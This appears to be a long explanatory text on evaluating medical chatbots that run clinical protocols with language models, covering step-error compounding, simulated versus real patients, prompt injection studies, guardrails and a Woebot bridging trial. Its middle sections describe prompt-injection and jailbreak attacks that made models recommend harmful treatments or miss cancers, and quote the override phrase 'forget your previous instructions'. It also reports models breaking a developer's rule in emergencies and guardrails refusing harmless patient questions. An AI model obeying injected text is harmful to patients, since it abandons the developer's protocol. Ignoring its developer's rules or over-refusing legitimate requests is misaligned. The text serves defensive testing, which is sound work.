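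The test ran GPT-4o five times on a set of 323 synthetic patient notes about headache, lower back pain and prostate cancer. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of needed actions that the system recommended with the share of its recommendations that were correct. The maximum is 1.

| Guideline | Notes | Possible actions | F1 for the exact pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 128 | 24 | 0.47 |
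| Lower back pain | 99 | 7 | 0.72 |
| Prostate cancer | 96 | 11 | 0.77 |

The system scored much higher on the simpler question of whether to refer the patient at all, but these scores are almost no evidence that the model followed the tree. They ranged from 0.85 to 1.00, and the system missed no referrals. Most of the test patients needed a referral: 98 of the 128 with headache, all 99 with back pain and 91 of the 96 in the prostate set. A program that referred everybody would have scored 0.87, 1.00 and 0.97.

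The pathway scores are more useful, because a patient with a dangerous headache needs the emergency department, not a routine appointment. An F1 of 0.47 means that the system often confused one action with another. It does not mean that 47% of patients took the right path, because the average gives rare actions the same weight as common ones.

Errors on the headache guideline arose because it depended heavily on negation, as when a note lists symptoms the patient does not have. The back pain guideline led to errors because it required reasoning about time, such as whether pain had lasted more than 12 weeks. Prostate pathways were easier because many depend on a laboratory value. Before testing, a developer can mark each branch of a protocol that depends on a negation or a duration and write extra test cases for it.

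### One hundred flowcharts

A team at the University of California San Diego built a chatbot, TriageMD, that helps people decide how urgently they need care. It uses 100 flowcharts adapted from the American Medical Association's 2011 family medical guide. The model reads the charts from a database, so clinicians can edit a chart without retraining the model. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* instead describes the AI as trained on the charts.

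Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, divide the work among three components:

1. **Choosing a chart.** A search compares the patient's age, sex and opening complaint with the chart descriptions and finds ten candidates. A language model picks one.
2. **Reading the reply.** Each chart consists of yes-or-no questions. A model judges whether the patient's reply is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds certain.
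3. **Replying.** A model puts the next question or the final advice into friendly language.

The system chose the right chart for 84.66% of opening complaints, and the right chart was among the search's top three results 95.29% of the time. Four language models wrote the complaints as simulated patients, and accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 90.6% depending on which one wrote them. Complaints that mentioned related symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, were a common source of error.

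For the second component, the researchers collected 37,200 synthetic replies and counted 99.10% of the system's decisions as acceptable. Acceptable decisions include staying at the same question and asking again, which is the safe choice when the chatbot asks "Are you more than three months pregnant?" and the patient says "I doubt it, but I guess it's possible". With vague replies like this one, the system made a confident wrong move only 0.31% of the time, but it made a confident correct move only 23% of the time and stayed at the same question in nearly all other cases. With clear replies, it moved on correctly about 97% of the time. The 99% is therefore the rate at which the system avoided a wrong move, and a patient who tends to hedge might have to answer many questions twice.

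Liu and colleagues tested one reply at a time, so they did not measure how often a whole conversation ends in the right place. They also did not score the third component, which could distort a correctly chosen question. They note that the system cannot yet detect or recover from its own errors, so if it picks the wrong chart at the start, the patient goes on answering the wrong questions.

### From single steps to whole conversations

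Suppose that each step has a 99% chance of being right and that errors are independent, which means that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that ten steps in a row are right is then

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

If the model has an 84% chance of choosing the right chart and a 90% chance of following it without error, its chance of taking a correct path from beginning to end is 0.84 × 0.90, or about 76%. It would make an error with nearly one patient in four, even though its accuracy per step is 99%.

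Real errors are not independent across steps, because the error rate depends on how the patient replies and people tend to keep their way of talking. In the flowchart tests, the system made a confident wrong move on 1.89% of brief replies and 0.35% of descriptive ones. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one such error is about 17% for a patient who always replies briefly and about 3% for one who always replies descriptively.

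Failures clustered in the same way on a history-taking platform. In *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*, Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues (2026) ran 100 simulated cases through three standard checklists. The results fully matched the reference in 96 cases for one checklist, 88 for another, and 87 for all three together. Of the 13 cases with any failure, 12 failed the second checklist, so at least three of the first checklist's four failures occurred in those same 12 cases. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about half a case.

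If every step has a 1% error rate, clustering can only move the 76% to somewhere between 74% and 84%. Ten steps can produce errors in at most 10% of conversations, and adding the 16% with the wrong chart leaves at least 74% of paths correct. If all the step errors fall on patients who already have the wrong chart, 84% of paths are correct.

The bigger danger is that the 1% error rate is wrong. Liu and colleagues measured it on isolated replies to known questions. In a conversation, the question that follows an error may not fit the patient, and the reply will be harder to interpret. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point at each step, only about 72% of ten-step conversations will be free of error, or 60% once the choice of chart is included, even though a test of the first step alone would still show 99% accuracy.

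By the same calculation, each step needs to be right about 99.9% of the time for 99% of ten-step conversations to be free of error. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer needs roughly 3,000 test replies with no errors.

A model that takes a wrong path through the protocol can still give the right advice, because two charts may both end with "see your doctor". But if it misreads a patient's answer about an emergency sign, that one mistake can be fatal even if every other step is right. It makes sense to focus most test cases on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm.

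### Added and omitted content

A tester scores a reply's content by listing what the protocol requires at that point, then marking what is missing and what is extra. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) did this for a chatbot that answers doctors' questions about guidelines at University College London Hospital. The model returns the numbers of the relevant lines in the guideline instead of writing an answer, and the software displays those lines.

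The researchers used two standard measures, *recall* (the share of needed lines that the chatbot displayed) and *precision* (the share of displayed lines that were needed). Recall was perfect on all six topics, but precision averaged 0.43. On hot swollen joints it was 0.10, or nine unnecessary lines for each useful one. Any system can achieve perfect recall by displaying the whole guideline, so recall means little without precision. Ive and colleagues consider low precision tolerable because doctors can filter what they read. An irrelevant line about dosing could mislead patients, who mostly can't do this filtering.

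Displaying approved lines prevents invented wording, but the model can still choose the wrong line. In one of the researchers' published example prompts, the question is how to define a hypertensive emergency. The sample answer, probably by mistake, is the number of the line that defines hypertensive *urgency*, the less dangerous condition.

### Repeated runs

Ive and colleagues ran each request five times in their automatic test but only once when doctors tried the chatbot, because the hospital's connection was poor. In 39 ratings of answers to questions on set topics, the doctors recorded one major omission, although recall in the automatic test had been perfect. The doctors may have applied a stricter standard than the answer key. But patients also get only one run, so a developer should report single-run results even if the average over several runs looks better.

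Two systems that both average 90% accuracy over five runs can fail in quite different ways. One may fail on the same tenth of the cases every time, so its developer can find those cases and fix them or exclude those patients. The other may fail at random, so that only 59% of its cases come out right in all five runs and any patient may get a wrong result on any day.

Consistency does not guarantee correctness either. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent and had the best triage agreement, but all three models made major safety errors and rated some cases as less urgent than they were.

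### Drift in long conversations

A model may follow its instructions at the start of a conversation and gradually stop as the text between the instructions and the latest message grows. Researchers have studied long conversations in general more than protocols. *ROUNDS* (2026), a paper on how models revise a diagnosis as evidence arrives over several turns, cites a study by Laban and colleagues titled "LLMs get lost in multi-turn conversation". *MedMT-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can remember and understand long medical conversations. Following a protocol requires both abilities, but a model can remember an instruction and still not act on it.

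A long conversation sometimes has only a small effect on a model's answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgments in health care, tested 19 model configurations both with all the questions in one continuous session and with each question in a fresh session. The accumulated conversation seemed to make the models agree slightly more strongly that people are responsible for their health behaviour, but the main findings did not change. This result may not apply to a safety-critical question that a model must still ask on the fiftieth day of insulin check-ins.

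Sun and colleagues' ten days with the activity chatbots could have shown how much a scripted programme drifts, but they did not publish question counts for each day. For now, a developer has to test for drift in the actual product. One way is to place the same critical moment, such as a mention of shakiness, early in some conversations and late in others, and compare how often the system responds correctly. The longest test conversation should be at least as long as the longest that patients will have.

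If code tracks the current step and the model sees only the current question and reply, a long history is unlikely to interfere. But the model also loses useful information. The system may ask a patient about a pregnancy she mentioned ten minutes ago, or miss a detail she gave before the relevant question. Storing such facts in structured fields partly solves this, as long as the model records them correctly.

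### Simulated patients and real ones

Most of these fidelity figures come from synthetic patients, which let a developer test thousands of cases cheaply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a large Oxford experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues, gives good reason to doubt that such figures predict how real people will fare. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

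| | Relevant condition named | Right action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who were not assigned a model chose the right action about as often as those who were, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Participants often left out important symptoms. Their first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the missing details came out later in only seven of those. The second loss was even larger. Participants' own answers included a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases, down from the models' 69%, because they did not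 pick up the correct suggestion. On average, a model offered 2.21 possible conditions, of which about a third were right, and participants' final choices were right only slightly more often.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to people's success.

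These were free conversations with general chatbots, so the results do not transfer directly to a wrapped system. A protocol that asks about each important symptom should reduce the first loss, because the patient no longer has to know which symptoms matter, and a single clear instruction at the end should reduce the second. The flowchart team suggests showing patients the top three charts as well as the system's own choice. The Oxford results are a reason for caution here, because the 95% figure for the top three helps only if patients can recognise the right chart.

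The Oxford data date from autumn 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models and human participants. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. Some tests from 2026 suggest that the first problem persists. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on patient conversations cut off at different points. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with a prompt designed to help. Instead, they often recommended care too early.

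A model can also reach the right conclusion without gathering the information it should, and a benchmark that scores only final answers would miss this. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how models sort reports of patient safety incidents under a hospital's policy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually reached the right verdict but were inconsistent in how they reached it. Some open models scored in the high 70s or 80s on verdicts but as low as 36.5 on detecting missing information.

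*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) traces the problem to test cases that arrive already written up, with the relevant facts selected. In an ordinary consultation, the clinician has to gather and select many of those facts while taking the history. The paper cites a classic outpatient study in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 patients. A wrapped system should therefore be tested with patients who begin with "I don't feel right" and reveal the rest only when asked.

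The same fidelity measures work with human volunteers. A developer can give them a scenario to act out, hide the protocol from them and score the transcripts as before. About 300 conversations without a missed critical question would rule out a miss rate above 1%, with 95% confidence. If the model scores much worse with volunteers than with simulated patients, the developer should use the volunteer scores in the safety case. Even these scores may overstate the model's fidelity, because a volunteer who acts out a severe headache is not in pain or frightened, and has no reason to hide anything or argue with the chatbot.

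## Testing whether users or documents can push the model off the protocol

Unlike volunteers in a fidelity test, some real users will try to make the chatbot misbehave, and others will push it toward dangerous responses because they are frightened. The original trial tested a rule-based chatbot, which had no instructions that a message could override, so it provides no evidence about how a language model running the protocol would respond to these users.

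If a patient types a command into a field for glucose readings, rule-based software rejects it because it is not a number and shows the question again. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the patient's message as one stretch of text, and it may follow part of the message as though the developer had written it. *Prompt injection* is text from a user or a document that the model follows in place of the developer's instructions. Even a long trial of rule-based software would record no cases of it.

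Rule-based software can still respond badly to odd input, as Tessa did when it praised a user for typing "Don't eat". But that praise was in the script, so the researchers could find it and remove it.

### Users, attackers and documents

For a hazard log, it is more useful to sort these attacks by who wrote the text than by technique, because the writer affects how often an attack will happen and who gets hurt. Security researchers usually sort them by technique. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, for example, separates direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around the model's safeguards.

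A curious or distressed user may press the model to depart from the protocol without planning to. For example, a patient whose insulin check-in ends with "stay at 20 units" may not believe it and ask three more times whether she could take a little extra that night. This will happen every day in any product with enough patients.

Hostile users want something the protocol withholds, such as a controlled drug, a dose for somebody else or an embarrassing screenshot. There are fewer of them, but they keep trying and tell each other what works. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes 256 adversarial test scenarios. In one, a simulated patient with a concealed high-risk history presses increasingly hard for an unsafe prescription. The evaluation still found some failures.

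Text that pushes the model off the protocol may also come from a referral letter, a scan or a web page that the system reads while the patient asks a normal question. Nobody in the conversation knows it is there. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that false medical details misled chatbots whether the errors were deliberate or accidental. A mistake that one clinic copies from another's notes could therefore do the same damage as an attack.

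### When an emergency is enough

Many developers rely on a written instruction to keep the model within its role. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested one such instruction on GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). They told each model that it was a support tool for clinicians, that FDA had not authorised it as a device, and that it must therefore not give specific directives on diagnosis or treatment, especially in urgent cases. They then asked each model about preventive care and about five emergencies, including cardiac arrest and opioid overdose, and repeated every request five times.

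On preventive care, both models ended up following the rule. In the emergencies, GPT-4 broke it in all 25 responses and Llama-3 in 13 of 25. Adding 48 examples from FDA guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates. An appeal designed to get around the rule worked on GPT-4 80% of the time, less often than simply describing an emergency.

Weissman and colleagues judged all of the advice clinically appropriate, and much of it was to call the emergency services. A model that refused to tell anyone to call an ambulance would have been worse. But their examples also include Llama-3 suggesting aspirin for an acute stroke, which can be dangerous before a scan has ruled out bleeding. In a wrapped system, the model may follow an instruction in routine conversations and break it when the situation seems to call for a different response. A protocol therefore needs its own emergency branch,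 with fixed text and a trigger that the developer has tested.

These were 2024 models, and newer ones may follow instructions better. But they also differ a good deal under pressure, as Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, found when they ran 466 risky patient questions as four-message conversations, with another language model writing the follow-ups:

| Model | Unsafe replies to first message | Unsafe replies to fourth message |
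|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 4.1% |

On the first message, the difference between the two models is within chance, so a developer who tested only single messages would have rated them about equally safe. Neither model had developer instructions, so these figures describe the models rather than a finished product. They are still a good reason for every test set to include patients who keep asking after a refusal.

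### Text that the patient did not write

The most widely reported medical study is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025). The researchers simulated conversations between a patient and a model in 12 clinical scenarios, running each scenario six times per model. In three of the six runs, software added text to the patient's message before it reached the model, to make the model recommend a particular unsuitable treatment. These treatments ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide (which causes severe birth defects) for nausea in pregnancy.

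In October 2025 they repeated only the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, five times each:

| Model | Scenarios | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All 12 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | All 12 | 36 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | All 12 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | Thalidomide | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thalidomide | 5 of 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Thalidomide | 4 of 5 |

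Of the 108 main attacks, 102 (94.4%) succeeded, while the model made unsafe recommendations in 4 of 108 control conversations. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsuitable recommendation remained in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

The abstract gives a success rate of 33 out of 36 for "extremely high-harm" scenarios, but the paper lists five of these scenarios, which makes 45 conversations. The results for "high" and "extremely high" harm seem to have been swapped. The individual failures are consistent with a swap, so the correct figure is probably 42 out of 45.

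The flagship results come from one scenario, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%. More importantly, the models were free to recommend any treatment, so the study is strong evidence about designs in which the model writes freely or answers open questions. It is much weaker evidence about a form-filling design, which has no field for recommending thalidomide.

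Images can carry such text too, which matters for a protocol that accepts a photograph of a wound or a glucose meter. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Nature Communications, 2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues made 594 attacks using 18 medical images, each showing a confirmed cancer. The attacks told the model to overlook the cancer, and in some, the text in the image was too faint or too small for a person to notice easily.

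| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models were already poor at interpreting these images, and nobody should have relied on them for diagnosis. Clusmann and colleagues also tried instructing the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. With the ethical instruction, the success rate of attacks on it fell from 64.8% to 27.8%.

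*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on surgical video, found the same weakness in somewhat newer models. Injected text cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 45% across 100 clips, and the accuracy of the other three models fell to between 21% and 26%. On clips with bleeding, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised one model's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered another's from 50% to 37%, so developers can't assume this common remedy helps.

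Having several models discuss a case and check one another's mistakes does not reliably protect against misleading text in the patient's record. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested this in *The Model Knows Better*, using exam-style questions with one misleading passage in the record. They counted how often the passage turned a right answer into the attacker's chosen wrong one. With Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 29% of cases for a single model and in 22% and 27% for two systems of cooperating models. With Llama-3.3-70B, it happened in 52% of cases for a single model and 61% for the one cooperative system they tested. Every model in the group reads the same record, so the same passage misleads most of them at once.

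Attacks seem to do more harm through the user's message than through a document. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested both routes on 13 open models, and all 13 did worse when the attack was in the user's message. Without defences, attacks in the user's message led to seriously harmful answers in 64.2% to 98.5% of cases, compared with 1.6% to 64.1% for attacks in a retrieved document. The two sets of attacks used different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The true rates are probably lower, because a language model graded the answers and the researchers counted every unreadable grade as harmful, which affected about 27% of grades for attacked cases.

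### Average failures and the worst failure

A developer may have thousands of ordinary conversations without a single departure from the protocol. That is good evidence about ordinary conversations. Let *P*(*u*) be the chance that a patient sends message *u*, and let fail(*u*) be the chance that the system mishandles it. A test on typical messages estimates the average:

average failure rate = Σ *P*(*u*) × fail(*u*)

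An attacker chooses *u*, so *P*(*u*) no longer matters, and the risk depends on the largest value of fail(*u*) among the messages the attacker can write. That value can be close to 1 even if no patient would ever type the message by chance. The 3,000 error-free test replies that would support a claim of 99.9% accuracy per step would not establish this maximum. FDA's proposed benchmark for staying within scope has the same limitation if the developer fixes the test messages in advance.

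Attackers can also try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, it would have reached 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The gap suggests that some targets resist attack no matter how often the attacker tries while others fail quickly, and a tester who tries each scenario only once can't tell which are which.

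The same model can resist attacks in one product and be vulnerable in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers got through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. The finished product therefore needs its own attack testing, even if the model's supplier provides security figures.

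Newer models are much harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's general test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 94.4% from the JAMA study therefore probably overstates the danger for a product built on one of the best current models. But none of the medical studies above tested Opus 5 or anything newer, and Anthropic's browser result applies to its own software. Many health products also run on smaller, cheaper models, which is why Lee, Jun and colleagues chose three of them for their main experiment.

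A useful test report for a wrapped system gives attack success rates by number of attempts for each scenario and kind of input. It also records how long the testers had and whether they could adapt to the system's replies. For testing documents, *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) provides 10,932 medical questions with misleading context, varying both the false claim and its apparent source. A fixed set like this is a good start, but people still need to attack the actual product.

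### A weakness that developers can reduce but not remove

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that better models will ever close the gap completely. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, makes the argument in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The post starts with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this reliably because a database can keep commands and data apart.

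A language model does not separate instructions from data. It uses all the text it reads, whoever wrote it, to predict the next fragment. Training a model to prefer the developer's instructions, or marking which part is data, makes an attack harder but does not enforce that separation. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated", and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

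The results for Opus 5 don't refute the post's argument, which is about guarantees and doesn't imply that all models are equally exposed. The attack success rate was 2% after 15 attempts. A rate that low would be acceptable for many hazards, but if a safety case requires that attacks never succeed, the model can't provide that guarantee.

Some designers reply that the model doesn't need to be incorruptible if a corrupted model can't do much. David C agrees and recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do. David C's post points to two 2025 papers on such designs, one by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH, and one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. It also repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its permissions should drop to that party's. A model reading a web page would then have no more power over a patient's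 dose than whoever wrote the page.

### What a limited model can still do

The earlier bound for form-filling designs no longer helps under attack, because an attacker may be able to make a misreading almost certain. But the attacker still can't get any action that *f* does not produce. If *x*′ denotes the form entries that the model produces under attack, the worst reachable action is the most harmful value of *f*(*x*′) over all the entries the software accepts.

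For a patient on 20 units of long-acting insulin, the largest single increase is 8 units under the Endotext table, 4 units under a 20% limit like UpDoc's, and 2 units under the rule that adds 2 units at a time.

These limits still let the dose keep rising if the attack continues. If false high readings continued for 30 days and the dose changed every three days, adding 2 units each time would raise the patient's dose from 20 to 40 units, and adding 20% each time would raise it to about 124. The developer therefore also needs a maximum total dose that a clinician sets and no message can raise.

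A dose ceiling does not stop an attack that makes the model omit information. If injected text causes the model to leave the symptom field empty, the dose stays the same when the protocol would have reduced it. A yes/no button that sends the answer directly to the code prevents this, though it makes one question slightly less natural.

A form-filling design adds very little danger from hostile users. A user could always type a false reading into the keypad of the rule-based version, and persuading the model to record the same reading produces the same dose. This comparison does not hold for a system that also reads letters or web pages, because a stranger could put a false reading in them but had no way to enter one through the keypad.

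Other limits restore other parts of the safety case:

| Limit | What the safety case can claim again | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks every entry and caps the total dose | No message can produce a dose above the ceiling | Patients with unusual but genuine values have to wait for a clinician |
| Code chooses the next step | No message can make the system skip a required question | Patients repeat things they have already said |
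| Patients see only approved sentences | No message can produce new medical advice | Unexpected questions get a stock reply, which frustrated Tessa's users |
| The model reads no outside documents | Strangers cannot reach the model through a record or web page | Patients have to list their own medicines and may forget some |
| A clinician approves large changes | A person sees the most dangerous actions first | Staff time, delay and the risk of routine approval |

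None of these helps with text that the model writes freely. A developer who wants the model to answer open questions has to rely on guardrails, which are separate checks on the model's inputs or outputs. Guardrails make failures less frequent but don't eliminate them.

### Guardrails and the patients they turn away

The simplest guardrail is a warning in the instructions. Mount Sinai reports that a one-line warning sharply reduced errors caused by made-up medical terms. Results against deliberate attacks are mixed. In one of the cooperative systems that Sakib and colleagues tested, a warning cut the attack success rate from 26.8% to 18.7% with Qwen but made almost no difference with Llama (60.9% and 61.1%).

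Filters that look for injected text do better, but mainly when the text gives the model an instruction. A false note that reads like an ordinary clinical opinion has no instruction for them to detect. Against one such note, the best existing defence still let through 31% of attacks with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

Sakib and colleagues therefore built a check that ignores who wrote the text. It separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from opinions about them. A model then compares each opinion with the findings alone and removes any that they do not support, and the system decides again. On exam questions, attack success fell to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and accuracy on questions without an attack changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. On free-text recommendations, which are closer to what a patient would read, 12% to 20% of answers under attack were still harmful.

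Stricter guardrails also block legitimate requests. In Sheoran and Hao's test, a filter on incoming messages cut the rate of unsafe replies to the fourth message from 78.8% to 26.6%, but it wrongly flagged 45% of harmless questions. A filter based on a stronger model flagged 16%. The harmless questions came from a set designed to look dangerous, so ordinary check-ins would probably cause fewer false alarms. But if the false-alarm rate were 1% and one message in 1,000 were hostile, the filter would still flag about ten harmless patient messages for every hostile message sent.

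Defences can also make a model refuse more harmless questions, and the size of this effect varies between models. In the *MPIB* tests, a combined defence raised refusals of harmless medical questions from 16.0% to 33.6% for Meditron-70B, but only from 3.1% to 3.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off in coding, where its Sonnet 5 model refuses more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 but also more legitimate ones.

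In an insulin check-in, wrongly refusing a message can cause serious harm. A crude guardrail might block "I took too much and I'm shaking" because it mentions an overdose. The developer should test the guardrail on real emergency messages, and should answer any message it flags with a fixed safety message or pass it to a nurse, never just refuse it.

### Recording the threat in the hazard log

The hazard log needs a separate entry for each source of pressure, because the controls differ. For a form-filling insulin app that also reads referral letters and answers simple questions, the entries might look like this:

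| Threat | Worst reachable action | Control outside the model | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frightened patient keeps asking for more insulin | The model writes that a little extra is fine | Code sends every question about doses to a fixed reply and offers a nurse | The model does not recognise the question as one about doses |
| A hostile user gets false readings onto the form | The dose rises to the ceiling | Limits on each change and on the total | About the same as with a keypad |
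| Someone has altered a referral letter | The app misses symptoms and does not cut the dose | Letters cannot fill in glucose or symptom fields | The letter still influences answers to open questions |

The second column should describe what the software permits. If nothing in the code prevents a dangerous dose, that dose is the worst reachable action, even if testers failed to obtain it.

Risk files usually combine the severity of a harm with its probability, but the probability of an attack is hard to estimate because it depends on other people's motives. The cautious approach is to assume the attack will succeed and ask whether the worst action the model could then take is tolerable. In the table's hostile-user case, it may well be, if the clinician has set a sensible ceiling. In the altered-letter case, it probably isn't as long as the model can use the letter to answer questions about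 insulin, so the developer should remove either the model's access to the letter or its ability to answer those questions.

If the worst action is tolerable only when it is rare, the entry has to rest on attack tests and include the number of attempts and the exact product version. It should also include a way to detect attacks in use. David C recommends logging enough to spot failed attempts, since attackers usually need several tries. In the insulin app, a run of rejected form entries from one patient, or from one clinic's letters, would be a reason to investigate.

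## Running a bridging study against the rule-based version

Fidelity scores and attack tests measure what a wrapped system does, but not whether patients still get better. A chatbot can ask every scripted question and resist every attack but still bore people who kept using the old version. A *bridging study* tests for such losses by comparing the new version with the one that already has trial evidence. It can be smaller than a new full trial because it relies on the original trial as evidence that the old version worked.

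Few developers have published one. The closest example comes from Woebot Health, whose chatbot Woebot leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT).

### Woebot with and without a language model

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, randomised 160 US adults to a generative version of Woebot (81 people) or a rule-based version (79) for two weeks in autumn 2023. Both had the same few features. Woebot asked users how they felt and why, then led those in a bad mood through an exercise for challenging negative thoughts and asked those in a good mood to write down three things they were grateful for. In the generative version, some of the replies came from a language model, mostly text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has since retired.

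All 15 authors worked at Woebot Health, and members of the study team graded the model's replies. An outside contractor, Lindus Health, recruited the participants and assigned them to the two versions. Neither the participants nor the study's statistician knew who had which version.

Users of the generative version never dealt with the model directly. Each message they typed went through several checks:

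1. A classifier looked for signs that the user might harm themselves or somebody else. If it found any, the message did not go to the model, and Woebot offered a list of helplines.
2. Another classifier checked that the message was on topic. It accepted "maybr" as a typing error but treated "forget your previous instructions" as off topic, and Woebot then steered the user back to the exercise.
3. The model received the message along with a short set of rules, such as not to diagnose, give medical advice or repeat a user's offensive language.
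4. Microsoft's content filter screened both the message and the reply, and Woebot's own software checked the reply's format and looked for banned words.

Before the launch, testers acted out 42 invented users and saw no violations of the guardrails. The trial itself produced these results:

| | Generative | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8–32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
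| Users' problems reflected accurately | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Days active | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |
| Participants who guessed their version correctly | 66% | 34% |

The bond score is part of a standard measure of working alliance, the relationship between a client and a therapist. Neither group had any serious adverse events or any adverse events related to the chatbot.

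The largest difference is in how accurately Woebot reflected what users told it. After a user described a problem, Woebot summed it up and asked whether it had understood, and the researchers counted how often the user agreed. In their example, a user mentions a stressful day and feeling depressed, Woebot says the stress seems to have left the user feeling down, and the user answers "pretty much".

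This is probably a real improvement in the conversation, but the two versions worked slightly differently. According to Woebot Health's own commentary on the trial, the rule-based version sorts a problem into categories, such as feeling low or trouble with relationships. A language model can paraphrase what the user just typed, and people readily agree with their own words. Both versions also had only one exercise for bad moods, so a misunderstanding could not send anyone to the wrong one. A product with ten exercises would need a separate test of whether it sends users to the right one.

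The last row of the table suggests that about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, since 66% of the generative group guessed correctly but only 34% of the rule-based group did. Woebot Health also reports that most people in both groups believed this. Participants' guesses were therefore unrelated to the version they used, so different expectations of AI are unlikely to explain the results.

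People using the generative version had 22% fewer exchanges with it than people using the rule-based version. Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version may be more efficient because it understood users sooner. It may also have delivered less therapy. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 143 fewer exchanges, so chance is not a very good explanation, although with this many measures one or two differences of that size would not be surprising. Symptom scores could help distinguish efficiency from a lower dose, but the trial's outcomes did not include depression or anxiety. The researchers also state that the trial was too small to detect differences between the groups.

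The similar scores for satisfaction and bond are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The interval for satisfaction runs from 2.4 points worse with the generative version to 1.4 points better, and the scores have a standard deviation of about six points. True satisfaction could therefore be nearly 0.4 standard deviations lower with the generative version, a difference about twice the size of Tessa's effect on concern about weight and shape.

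The 81 people in the generative group had about 21,600 exchanges and received 2,207 generated replies. If an exchange means one message and one reply, the model wrote only about a tenth of the replies they read. A developer whose model writes every reply therefore cannot assume that users would like that product as much.

### No failures in 2,207 replies

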